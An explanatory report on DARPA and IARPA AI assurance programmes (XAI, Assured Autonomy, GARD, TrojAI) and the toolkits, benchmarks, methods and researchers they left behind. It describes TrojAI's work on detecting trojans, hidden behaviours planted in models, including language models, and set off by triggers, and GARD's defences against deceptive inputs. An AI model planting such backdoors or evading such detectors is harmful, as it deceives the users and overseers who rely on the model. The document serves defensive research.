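# What Fixed-Term AI Assurance Programmes Leave Behind: Tools, Datasets and Trained Researchers

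## What these programmes are and what they leave behind

In engineering, assurance means evidence and argument that give justified confidence that a system will behave as required. Engineers have traditionally gathered that evidence by following safety standards during design and then testing the finished product. This approach works poorly for AI systems built by machine learning, because nobody writes out their behaviour line by line and some keep learning after they enter service. Since 2017 governments and foundations have funded research programmes, each lasting a few years, to address parts of this problem by making AI systems explainable, verifiable, resistant to attack or free of hidden behaviour.

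Two American agencies ran four of these programmes. The older one, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), was founded in 1958 amid alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik. It is part of the Pentagon, which DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* now calls the Department of War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), DARPA had about 100 programme managers, a budget of $3.5 billion in 2021 and no laboratories of its own. It contracts out its research. In fiscal 2020 companies did 62 per cent of the work by value and universities 18 per cent, so most of the know-how that a DARPA programme builds up is outside the agency from the start.

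The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) copies the DARPA model for the American intelligence agencies. It has no operational mission and does not deploy technology itself. *IARPA*, an archived web page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes the intelligence agencies as the customers who should take up its results. IARPA is still operating. *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026) reported in July that it had opened a digital platform to connect companies with the intelligence agencies' requirements.

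### How a fixed-term programme runs

A programme begins with its manager, who comes from a university, a company or another part of government for a limited term. IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM* describes the job as choosing the goals, writing the test criteria, setting the milestones and managing the money for a programme that typically lasts three to five years. DARPA's *Program Managers* puts a manager's usual stay at under five years. According to the Congressional Research Service, DARPA's managers may choose proposals without the peer review that the National Science Foundation requires, but DARPA's leadership must agree to start or stop a project.

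The manager publishes a call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement. Much of the detail here comes from two of these calls. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) came out in August 2016, with proposals due that November and work planned from May 2017. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) came out in February 2019, with work planned from December. Both calls exclude research that would mainly produce "evolutionary improvements". DARPA deliberately sets ambitious goals and accepts that many programmes will not meet them.

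Several teams, called performers, win contracts and work on the same problem in parallel. The programme moves through phases, each harder than the last. In XAI's first phase, which lasted 18 months, each team demonstrated its system on test problems it chose. In the second, which lasted 30 months, the teams faced common problems. GARD's plan had phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. Its performers would start with a single sensor, such as one camera, go on to several, and finish with combinations such as video and sound.

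Milestones can be very exact. For GARD, DARPA defined a score called the Defense Figure of Merit:

(M − P) / (N − P)

Here N is a model's accuracy when it is not under attack, P is its accuracy under attack without the new defence, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence. A score of 1 means that the defence recovers all the accuracy lost to the attack. Suppose an image classifier gets 90 per cent of pictures right in normal use and 10 per cent under attack without the defence. The Phase 1 target was a score above 0.3, which for this classifier means more than 34 per cent accuracy under attack. The target was 0.7 in Phase 2, or 66 per cent, and 0.95 in Phase 3, or 86 per cent.

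A test-and-evaluation team, which does not compete with the performers, measures the results. For XAI, the government supplied the evaluator and took no bids for the role. GARD split the work between a contractor that would build the testing software and a government evaluator that would run the tests. DARPA barred any organisation with a contract to develop defences from the testing contract. *TrojAI*, IARPA's web page for its programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, lists four lead performers and four testing partners, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The programme relied on sequestered data, which is test data the researchers never see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report, describes how performers submitted their software in self-contained packages, which the testers ran on hidden AI models.

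Independent testing is expensive. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, put it at a quarter of the agency's budget in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps* gives his figure of around $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified programme. The money pays for datasets, scoring software and public rankings, which other researchers can continue to use if someone keeps them online.

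A programme can stop early. DARPA's managers may end a project that misses its milestones and move the funds elsewhere, and a former IARPA director used to warn managers against funding their "pet rocks". Otherwise the programme stops on its end date, when both the funding and the staff go. *Our Research*, DARPA's archive of finished programmes, warns readers that managers and support teams typically move on and may not be available to answer questions about their work. About a quarter of DARPA's managers leave each year. The agency regards this turnover as healthy because people who come for a short time want to get something done, but the Congressional Research Service also records the complaint that DARPA repeats work because it has too little institutional memory. Once a manager has left, it may also be nobody's job at the agency to check that a toolkit still runs.

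### The cases

The four American programmes each went after a different kind of evidence about AI systems.

| Programme | Funder | Dates | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | 2017 to 2021 | Enable users to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | Undated on DARPA's page | Create technology for the continual assurance of physical systems that learn, such as autonomous vehicles |
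| GARD | DARPA | Planned for 48 months from December 2019 | Develop a theory of defensible AI, general defences against deceptive inputs, and realistic tests of those defences |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Call in 2019, work from 2020, last test rounds in 2024 | Deliver software that detects hidden malicious behaviour in AI models before anyone deploys them |

The dates for XAI come from *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by people who worked on the programme. "Continual assurance", in the second row, is a term from DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* for assurance that engineers give provisionally when they design a system, then monitor and update while the system is in use. The older standards assumed that a system stops changing once it is in service, which is not true of a vehicle that keeps learning.

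Europe has had programmes of the same family, including Confiance.ai in France and the Assuring Autonomy programme in Britain.

### Transition

Research managers call it "transition" when a result passes to a user outside the programme, such as a military office or a company. Official definitions vary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts only military users. Its *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) defines transition as the migration of new technology from research to the armed forces and the offices that buy equipment for them. The Congressional Research Service allows two broader readings. In one, a specific technology moves to any organisation that will develop, deploy or sell it. In the other, a transfer of knowledge and capability alone can count.

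The choice of definition affects which results of AI assurance programmes count as transitions. A university laboratory that installs a toolkit from GARD would not count under GAO's definition but would under the broader ones. A former performer who takes a job testing AI for the Navy might count only as a transfer of knowledge. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported that the Pentagon had no standard definition when GAO looked and let its agencies choose their own. Any claim that a programme "transitioned" therefore needs to specify who received the work and which definition applies.

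Transition is hard partly because of how the Pentagon divides its research budget. DARPA pays for basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, but not for the later stages, in which engineers turn a working demonstration into a component and then into a system that a service can buy. Buyers often want something more mature than research agencies will fund, a gap known in the field as the "valley of death". GAO found in 2015 that DARPA gave transition a lower priority than creating radically new technology. Software probably costs less to transition than an aircraft, since new users can download it, but somebody still has to pay for its upkeep.

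### Four kinds of product

Fixed-term AI assurance programmes mostly leave behind software toolkits, datasets and benchmarks, evaluation methods, and trained people. These last for different reasons and become less useful in different ways.

A toolkit is a maintained software library that others can install and build on. It can outlive its programme if another organisation takes over the source code, but it decays when the software it depends on changes and nobody updates it. In its 2016 call for XAI, DARPA asked for source code and documentation, and encouraged performers to deliver software that others could maintain and modify without any program the performers had kept back.

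Datasets need much less care. A benchmark, a fixed task with its data and score, can last for years because each paper that reports a result on it gives the next researcher a reason to do the same. It loses its value when researchers tune their methods to its quirks, or when the AI systems people use become too advanced for it. TrojAI had both problems while it was still running. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted, meaning they learned the peculiarities of one round of tests and did worse elsewhere. The programme also had to move its test rounds from image classifiers in 2020 to large language models in 2024, and even then it left models of more than seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) largely to others.

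An evaluation method is a way of measuring, such as GARD's score or TrojAI's practice of testing on hidden models. It can survive without any code, since a later team can build its own version from the description. It becomes less useful as attacks change, because a defence that scored well against the attacks of 2019 may do nothing against newer ones. DARPA tried to guard against this by requiring GARD's testing contractor to add new attacks as researchers published them, but that contract covered only the life of the programme.

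Trained people are the students, engineers and managers who learned the field with the programme's funding. They can take what they know, including what nobody wrote down, into new posts, but the field loses that knowledge if they move into unrelated work. Managers sometimes set out to create such a group. In IARPA's podcast *Disbelief to Doubt*, Rob Rahmer describes a manager's job as expanding a research community, or building one where the subject is too narrow to have one already. Managers also move on to new posts themselves. IARPA's *Our People* describes how one of them, Jill Crisman, took a Pentagon post drawing up the department's AI plans and then became head of the Digital Safety Research Institute.

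The four kinds also depend on one another. Source code is far easier to get running again when someone who wrote it still works in the field, and a benchmark needs somebody who remembers why its designers left certain cases out.

### Goals, deliverables and unplanned results

What these programmes leave behind is often planned from the start rather than salvaged from a failure to solve the problem, as their calls for proposals show. A programme's stated goal is to solve a problem, but its contracts also require performers to hand over deliverables, which frequently include a toolkit.

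The goal of XAI was for users to understand an AI system and trust it to the right degree. No contract can oblige a university to achieve that, but DARPA could require "software libraries and toolkits" at the end of the second phase, together with source code and a final technical report. GARD's deliverables include a maintained library of attacks and defences and a testbed "in a form usable by other organizations", which was scheduled to be ready for transition by the last phase. For Assured Autonomy, DARPA promised publicly available tools for both commercial and military use. If engineers still use one of these tools years later, the programme has delivered something it was meant to, even if it missed its goal. However, the popularity of a toolkit for testing defences is not evidence that any of the defences work.

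Delivery is harder to distinguish from success in TrojAI, because the goal was itself a piece of software. IARPA wanted a detector that was quick, accurate, robust and easy for users to integrate. A performer could deliver a program that installs without trouble but still fails to meet that goal because it misses hidden behaviour.

Software delivered to the government is also not necessarily released to the public. For XAI, DARPA strongly encouraged open-source licensing, but the minimum it sought was "Government Purpose Rights", which let the government and its contractors use the software for government work but give no rights to anyone else. Whether a university in another country can build on a toolkit may therefore depend on the licensing terms the performer chose when it signed.

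Unplanned results are those that appear in neither the goal nor the contract. In TrojAI, performers were looking for trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a chosen trigger, but they kept getting alarms from models that no one had tampered with. Reese and colleagues list among the programme's unexpected lessons that ordinary models can pick up false shortcuts from their training data, such as a link between cows and grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these much like planted trojans. The finding made the detectors' task harder and gave later researchers a problem that was not in the call.

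Some products fall between these categories. Neither the XAI call nor the GARD call lists trained researchers as a deliverable, though any such programme inevitably produces some. Public datasets are closer to planned products. In a briefing, IARPA (2017) describes publishing results and data, as far as possible, as a standard feature of its programmes. TrojAI's designers intended from the start to share their datasets with outside researchers, but they report less engagement from those researchers than they had hoped for.

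## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

Early AI programs reasoned by explicit rules, so they could list the steps behind an answer, but they were expensive to build and often failed on real problems. Machine-learning models do far better, but they work from internal representations that mean little to the person who has to act on their output. DARPA began planning its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 to address this problem. David Gunning managed it until 2019, when Matt Turek took over for the second half.

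### The goal

In its 2016 call, DARPA wanted users to be able to understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. It described these users as people who depend on a system's output. For example, an intelligence analyst gets recommendations from software that sifts large amounts of data, and has to work out which are false alarms. A test operator has to decide when a new autonomous system is fit for a mission. Explanations were supposed to help these users understand why the system made a particular decision, where it was strong or weak, and how it would behave in future. DARPA also hoped users could correct a system's mistakes, but warned that this was beyond most machine learning of the time.

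The goal is harder to meet because it is for users to trust a system "appropriately". An explanation that raises a user's trust does harm if the system is wrong, so explanations have to lower trust in some cases and raise it in others.

DARPA also had a more modest version of the goal. It assumed that the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, were the hardest to explain, and that easily understood methods, such as decision trees, were less accurate. It therefore wanted a portfolio of techniques that would let developers choose their own balance between accuracy and explainability. The Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), a synopsis on the website of the Pentagon's testing office, presents this portfolio as the goal. With so many teams, the programme was almost certain to produce some sort of portfolio, whereas nobody could be sure that explanations would help users. DARPA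 could also expect the toolkit, since the call had already made it a deliverable.

### The teams

DARPA chose eleven teams to develop explainable systems. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists seven led by universities (Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, Texas at Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers) and four led by companies and research institutes (Charles River Analytics, PARC, SRI International and Raytheon BBN). Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems, and three on both. Oregon State's eight computer scientists had $7.1 million over four years, according to *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (Frandzel, 2022).

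Each team had to produce both a model and an interface that explained the model to a user. Their approaches differed widely:

- Raytheon BBN matched individual units inside a neural network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its software could then answer that an object was a bicycle because it had both.
- Texas at Dallas built models from probability and logic that people could inspect directly.
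- Charles River Analytics ran experiments on a finished model, adding and removing concepts to see how each one changed the output, and turned the results into a narrative of causes.
- Rutgers picked out the training examples that would best teach a user why the model had reached its decision.

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. With IHMC's help, it drew up a framework for the first round of tests. The framework covered the quality of explanations, users' satisfaction with them, users' mental models (how they think the system works), their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

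The framework also set out four conditions to compare, in which users saw an explanation for every decision, saw partial explanations, saw none, or worked with a conventional system that could not explain itself. The condition without explanations matters most for judging the programme's goal. If researchers compare people who have an AI system and its explanations with people who have no help, they cannot tell whether any benefit came from the explanations or from the AI itself.

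### How a saliency map works

Several teams used saliency maps, which are pictures showing the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. XAITK's *Concepts of Saliency and Explainability in AI*, the documentation for software that came out of the programme, divides the methods into two groups. White-box methods read the model's internal values while it runs. They are usually quick, but they need access to those values and have to fit the model's design. Black-box methods alter the input and record how the output changes.

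The simplest black-box method hides one part of the image at a time. Suppose a classifier looks at a photograph of a dog on a lawn and gives the label "dog" a score of 0.92. The software then takes these steps:

1. It divides the photograph into a grid, say ten patches by ten.
2. It covers one patch and runs the classifier again. If covering the dog's face cuts the score to 0.40, the importance of that patch is 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52.
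3. It uncovers that patch and covers the next. Hiding some grass might lower the score only to 0.91, an importance of 0.01.
4. After all 100 patches, it colours each one according to its importance and lays the colours over the photograph.

The face would stand out on this map, and the grass would hardly show. If the grass stood out, the developer would have reason to suspect that the model had learned to recognise lawns rather than dogs. A patch can also have a negative value. If the score rises to 0.95 when the software hides a cat in the corner, the cat had been lowering the score for "dog".

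Hiding one patch at a time can miss important areas. In a photograph of two dogs, either dog might be enough for a high score, so covering one would change little and both would look unimportant. The RISE method hides many randomly chosen areas at once and works out which areas tend to be visible when the score is high. The RISE paper used up to 8,000 masked copies of a single image, each of which the model had to process.

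A saliency map shows where the important evidence is but not how the model uses it. The software's developers, Hu, Tunison and colleagues (2023), warn in *Xaitk-Saliency* that such maps can mislead people and do not always reflect the model faithfully. They work at Kitware, a software company that was part of Berkeley's team. In one demonstration they compared two models that detect objects in aerial images. The models scored 30.8 and 25.9 on a standard measure of accuracy and detected many of the same objects with high confidence. The maps suggested that one recognised pedestrians by the head and feet and the other by the torso. Hu and colleagues left open whether the quality of a model's maps indicates how well it will perform on new images.

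### What changed and what failed

DARPA dropped its plan to test the teams on common problems in the second phase. In their 2021 retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*, Gunning and colleagues explain that trying a variety of approaches in many fields soon seemed more valuable. The teams therefore studied a wider range of problems, but nobody could rank them against one another at the end, because a study of advice to self-driving cars, for instance, has different users, tasks and measures from a study of radiologists reading scans.

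IHMC's part of the plan changed as well. DARPA had asked for a computational model of explanation, software that could predict how well an explanation would work. The psychology team was to deliver the model after 24 months, check its predictions against the other teams' results each year, and hand over the software at the end. Gunning and colleagues call this "a bridge too far". The timetable that Gunning and Aha published in 2019 already lists a "theoretical model" instead, and the team eventually delivered descriptive models, which set out the stages of explanation without predicting results. Developers could have used a working computational model to discard weak designs with little effort, but without one they still have to try each new kind of explanation on people.

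One of DARPA's starting assumptions also turned out to be too simple. Gunning and colleagues report evidence that making a model explain itself can improve its accuracy, perhaps because the explanations give it something extra to learn from. Turek's slides on the programme, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, include an example from Berkeley called Guided Zoom, which compares the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence it used in training and can then correct the decision. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 per cent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. These are modest gains from a single technique, and Gunning and colleagues leave the question of when to expect them to later work.

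### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 took part unsupervised, many of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Turek reports mixed results. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they were more useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also worsen people's performance. The slides do not give the size of these effects, so it is hard to know how far to rely on the findings.

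Some of the results are weaker evidence for DARPA's goal than they seem. People may like an explanation that doesn't help them do their work. Berkeley found that users trusted a self-driving system more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself, but the added trust was not necessarily appropriate. In a study by Rutgers and GE Healthcare, radiologists checked scans for signs of a collapsed lung, with example images as explanations. They were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition, so users can apparently understand a system without becoming equally good at the task it is meant to help with.

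Oregon State's experiments show in more detail how hard it was to find an explanation that worked. The team wanted to know whether people with no training in AI could judge when to let an AI system act for them. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes the first experiment, in which 124 participants watched an AI player control a tank in a simple strategy game and choose which quarter of the map to attack. One group got no explanations. A second saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the rewards the AI expected from its options, and a fourth saw both.

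Each session lasted two hours and covered 14 decisions. Participants predicted each move and then saw what the AI did. All but the first group also saw an explanation. At the end, participants described in writing how they thought the AI worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results of the whole series. Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. The reward bars helped people predict the AI's moves more than the saliency maps did, but every group's success varied greatly from one decision to the next. No group showed signs of improving with practice. In later work, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues argue that the traditional way of scoring predictions can give misleading results,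 which raises doubts about the prediction test.

The Oregon State team then wondered whether people had struggled because the AI had no coherent model of the game for them to grasp. They built a new player that planned by looking ahead through possible moves, and ran a study with 22 students. The 11 who saw explanations of the planning version made 48 comments that drew on an explanation to discuss the AI's reasoning, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw a version without look-ahead. This was encouraging, but the group was small, and comments were counted whether or not they were correct.

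The team got its clearest result by changing how people used the explanations. It adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises. At each decision, users wrote down what they expected to happen, what did happen and why, and what they would change. Another group saw the same explanations but did not follow the procedure. People who followed it reported an average of 13.2 problems, against 6.3 in the other group. They also found more of the AI's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Alan Fern, who led the Oregon State team, told Frandzel that good tools were "only part of the story". Because both groups had explanations, the experiment is good evidence for the procedure but does not show that people do better with explanations than without them.

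### What the programme left

The main product was the Explainable AI Toolkit, or XAITK. *XAITK* (2021), the paper that introduced it, gives its aims as gathering the programme's results in one public place and helping to move the useful ones to interested partners. The teams contributed code, data, publications and reports. The toolkit's developers also built two software frameworks, one for data analysis and one for autonomous systems, so that users could run different teams' algorithms through a common interface. According to XAITK's home page, the contributors supplied their own licences, so anyone reusing an item has to check its terms.

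Much of the collection is an archive. The part that best fits the definition of a toolkit is xaitk-saliency, the library that Hu and colleagues describe. In 2023 it had saliency methods for models that classify images, detect objects, retrieve similar images, or learn to act by trial and error. All were black-box methods, so the library can work with models built in different software. It has separate components for altering an image and for drawing the saliency map, and users can combine them. Worked examples cover chest X-rays, fish species and a video game. DARPA and the Air Force paid for the work in the 2023 paper, which came out two years after the programme ended. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* reports that the toolkit later moved to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a Pentagon programme that builds software for testing AI models.

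The library is much narrower than the research behind it. It does not cover Charles River's narratives or Rutgers's teaching examples, and according to its documentation it still focuses on images. It is also built around saliency, which on its own did not significantly improve people's understanding in Oregon State's experiment. However, saliency by masking has a practical advantage for testing a model because it does not require access to the model's internals. Hu and colleagues name data scientists, researchers and machine-learning practitioners as their main users, whereas DARPA started the programme for analysts and operators.

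The programme also left two methods for evaluating explanations. One is the explanation scoring system, which a group under Eric Vorm at the Naval Research Laboratory developed for the final year, when there were no common problems to score. It scores the design of a user study, not the explanation itself. An assessor looks at the task, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis, among other elements. A well-designed study can score highly even if it finds the explanation useless.

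The other method is IHMC's descriptive model of explanation. In the version that Gunning and Aha published, an explanation changes the user's mental model, which affects how well the user and the system perform together, and the experience leads to trust or mistrust. Researchers can measure each stage, so if an explanation fails to improve performance, they can check whether users misunderstood it or understood it but could not use it.

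### Whether explanations help people decide

Gunning and colleagues concluded in 2021 that there was no universal solution to explainable AI, because different users need different explanations. They also credited XAI with stimulating research inside and outside the programme. All four had a stake in the programme, as its two managers, the head of its evaluation team and a contractor who had supported it.

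Later research gives a more independent test. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people had to classify something correctly. It used the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores (their standard deviation). People who had AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52, across 4,589 participants, but that figure includes the benefit of the predictions themselves. The difference between people who had both predictions and explanations and people who had only predictions was 0.09, across 7,706 participants.

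For example, if people with AI predictions alone got 70 per cent of cases right, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding explanations would raise the average to only 70.9 per cent.

The true gain may be smaller still. The difference was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which could easily have been chance, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, including saliency maps, 0.07 for examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the model to give another answer. This suggests that the lack of a winner in Oregon State's game was not peculiar to that experiment.

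This evidence does not cover everything DARPA hoped for. Haag measured accuracy, not whether people trusted the AI at the right moments, and left out studies that asked participants to predict what a model would do, one of the more direct tests of understanding. An average can also hide a benefit in the difficult cases where, according to Turek, explanations help most. But task performance was one of the programme's own measures, and explanations seem to improve it very little beyond what the AI's predictions already do.

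The programme's practice of testing explanations on people did not become normal in the field. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* describes a search of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 126, or 0.7 per cent, included tests on people. The researchers had expected 30 or 40 per cent. They filtered the papers by keyword before reading any, so they may have missed some tests. However, half of the papers with claims that people could interpret their methods included no test of those claims.

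Researchers are still trying to agree on how to run such tests. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where participants worked on experiment designs that different research groups could reuse. DARPA had a similar aim for the common test problems it planned in 2016.

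## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme and the verification tools it left

Assured Autonomy aimed to produce stronger evidence than an explanation can give. It dealt with vehicles that steer, navigate or avoid obstacles using components that learn from data. If one of these components misreads a camera image and an aircraft leaves the taxiway, an explanation afterwards comes too late to prevent it.

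### The aim, the tools and the dates

In an August 2017 briefing, the programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said DARPA wanted methods that would "guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments". DARPA also promised public tools that engineers could build into their design software. This was a more modest aim, because DARPA could deliver all the tools without coming close to the guarantee.

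DARPA argued in the briefing that testing alone was not enough, citing a RAND estimate that traditional testing of self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. One of its targets was therefore to cut physical trials from between 10,000 and 100,000 to a thousandth of that number by the last phase. Another was to limit monitoring software to 10 per cent of a vehicle's computing resources. DARPA labelled these targets as illustrations and told bidders to propose their own, so the targets are a looser standard than GARD's score.

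DARPA scheduled the programme to run for 48 months, from May 2018 to April 2022, in phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. It seems to have started on time, because DARPA reported in January 2020 that the 18-month first phase had recently ended. The April 2022 end date comes only from the plan.

DARPA divided the work into four areas. Teams in three of them developed design tools, monitors that work while the vehicle is running, and software for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence supports a claim about safety. Teams in the fourth supplied vehicles and tested the methods on them. DARPA barred these teams from developing the methods they tested.

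### How to prove something about a neural network

A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes the results through a simple function, usually over many layers. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Ordinary testing runs the network on a sample of inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

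Take a tiny network with two inputs:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Suppose x1 can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and x2 anything from 0.1 to 0.3, and an engineer needs to know that y is always positive. The simplest method carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

1. The lowest value of x1 − x2 is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the highest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. ReLU leaves this range as it is.
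2. The lowest value of x1 + x2 − 1 is 0.4 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.5, and the highest is 0.6 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.1. Every value is negative, so ReLU turns them all into 0.
3. The output y is therefore between 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

That proves y is positive for all the infinitely many inputs in the range.

The same method does badly on ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1), which is always 0. Each term lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they could vary separately, so it puts the answer between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. That range contains the true answer but is too wide to prove even that the output stays below 0.1. In a deep network, this excess width can grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

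Tighter methods track how each quantity depends on the inputs. Here x1 is always positive, so ReLU(x1) is just x1, and x1 − x1 cancels to 0. A ReLU is harder to handle when its input could have either sign, such as an input between −1 and 1. A verifier can enclose the ReLU between two straight lines, which introduces some slack, or treat the negative and positive cases separately, which is exact. But 20 such ReLUs could produce more than a million combinations of cases, so the leading tools use straight-line bounds to rule out as many cases as they can and split only the rest. A run ends in a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property) or a timeout.

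Engineers at Collins Aerospace, an aviation company, used Marabou, one of the verifiers on the programme's list of tools, to analyse a Boeing neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction and closer than 2,750 metres. The analysis also revealed a fault, in which the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

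Someone has to write down a property before a tool can prove it. This is feasible when a network's inputs are a few distances and angles, but much harder when they are camera images, because no engineer can specify every image that shows a taxiway.

### Run-time monitoring on a taxiing aircraft

When engineers cannot prove that a network is safe, they can add monitoring software that they can check. This software switches to a safe alternative when it detects a problem with the network, an approach known as run-time assurance. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that the monitors may have to meet aviation's highest standard, and that engineers would then have to show that no failure of the network could disable them.

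Collins, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota built a system of this kind for a Boeing aircraft that taxis by itself. Its neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the steering depends on that estimate. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

- The GPS monitor estimates the distance from the centreline by adding up velocity readings. It is the preferred source.
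- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it can also correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up readings of acceleration, for use when neither of the others is available.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training images. Its result helps the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or stop.

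A selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. The contingency manager then chooses between normal speed, slow and halt, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager automatically from formal specifications, with proofs that the software was correct.

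To test the system, the team deliberately trained a network badly. They trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained it on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the monitors can handle a fault their designers had in mind, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to miss an unexpected one.

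Taxiing is also a favourable case because GPS provides an independent check on the network and the aircraft can stop. Cofer asks whether engineers can always find monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. In the programme's later work on avoiding collisions, where the aircraft could not stop, Collins used a second route planner as the backup. Collins's software predicted where each planner's route would take the aircraft and chose between them. The demonstrations included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network.

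Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, used probability to express how far the taxiing network could be relied on, instead of building a guard around it. They suggest that regulators could use such a figure when approving a component, and that a vehicle could use it in operation to decide when to switch to a backup.

### The trials in the air, on land and under water

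DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first-phase trials on three kinds of vehicle.

In the air trials, Boeing worked with Collins, the contractor SGT and the University of California, Berkeley, using a simulator and a small aircraft on the ground. During the live exercise, the system detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the camera image became noisy or obscured, the system stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue.

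HRL Laboratories and an Army vehicle centre ran the land trials on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. HRL's tools calculated conditions in which the AI system might fail, and the researchers confirmed in simulation that these conditions led to unsafe behaviour. On the real vehicle, a learned component sorted the points from a laser scanner into ground and everything else so the vehicle could detect obstacles. HRL had verified that the component had certain mathematical properties, and DARPA reported that it performed significantly better than a baseline system.

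For the underwater trials, Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on a vehicle that inspects structures on the seabed. It had to follow a set path with no map of the area. The learned component reduced the mission's time and energy use and combined what would usually be several missions into one. These performance gains matter to the Navy, but they are not evidence of safety.

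DARPA was describing its own programme, and its account gives no failure rates or numbers of runs for any of the three systems. However, Neema said "important work" remained before anyone could use the technologies in the real world, including covering more hazards and coping better with changes in the environment.

### The tools and the portal

The programme put its tools on a website, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, which lists about 25 of them. The best known do different jobs:

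- Marabou turns a question about a neural network into a set of constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them all. If the constraints describe a failure and no such input exists, the network is safe in that respect.
- NNV, from Vanderbilt, calculates the set of outputs that a network can produce from a given set of inputs. It can also analyse a network that controls a physical system.
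- Scenic is a programming language for describing the surroundings of a robot or car, with probabilities attached. An engineer can use it to generate many varied scenes for a simulator.
- VerifAI, from Berkeley, is a toolkit for designing and analysing systems that contain AI components.
- The ALC Design Studio, also from Vanderbilt, brings modelling, data collection, training and verification together in one place.

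The list also has entries with a looser connection to assurance, such as a fast version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing algorithm.

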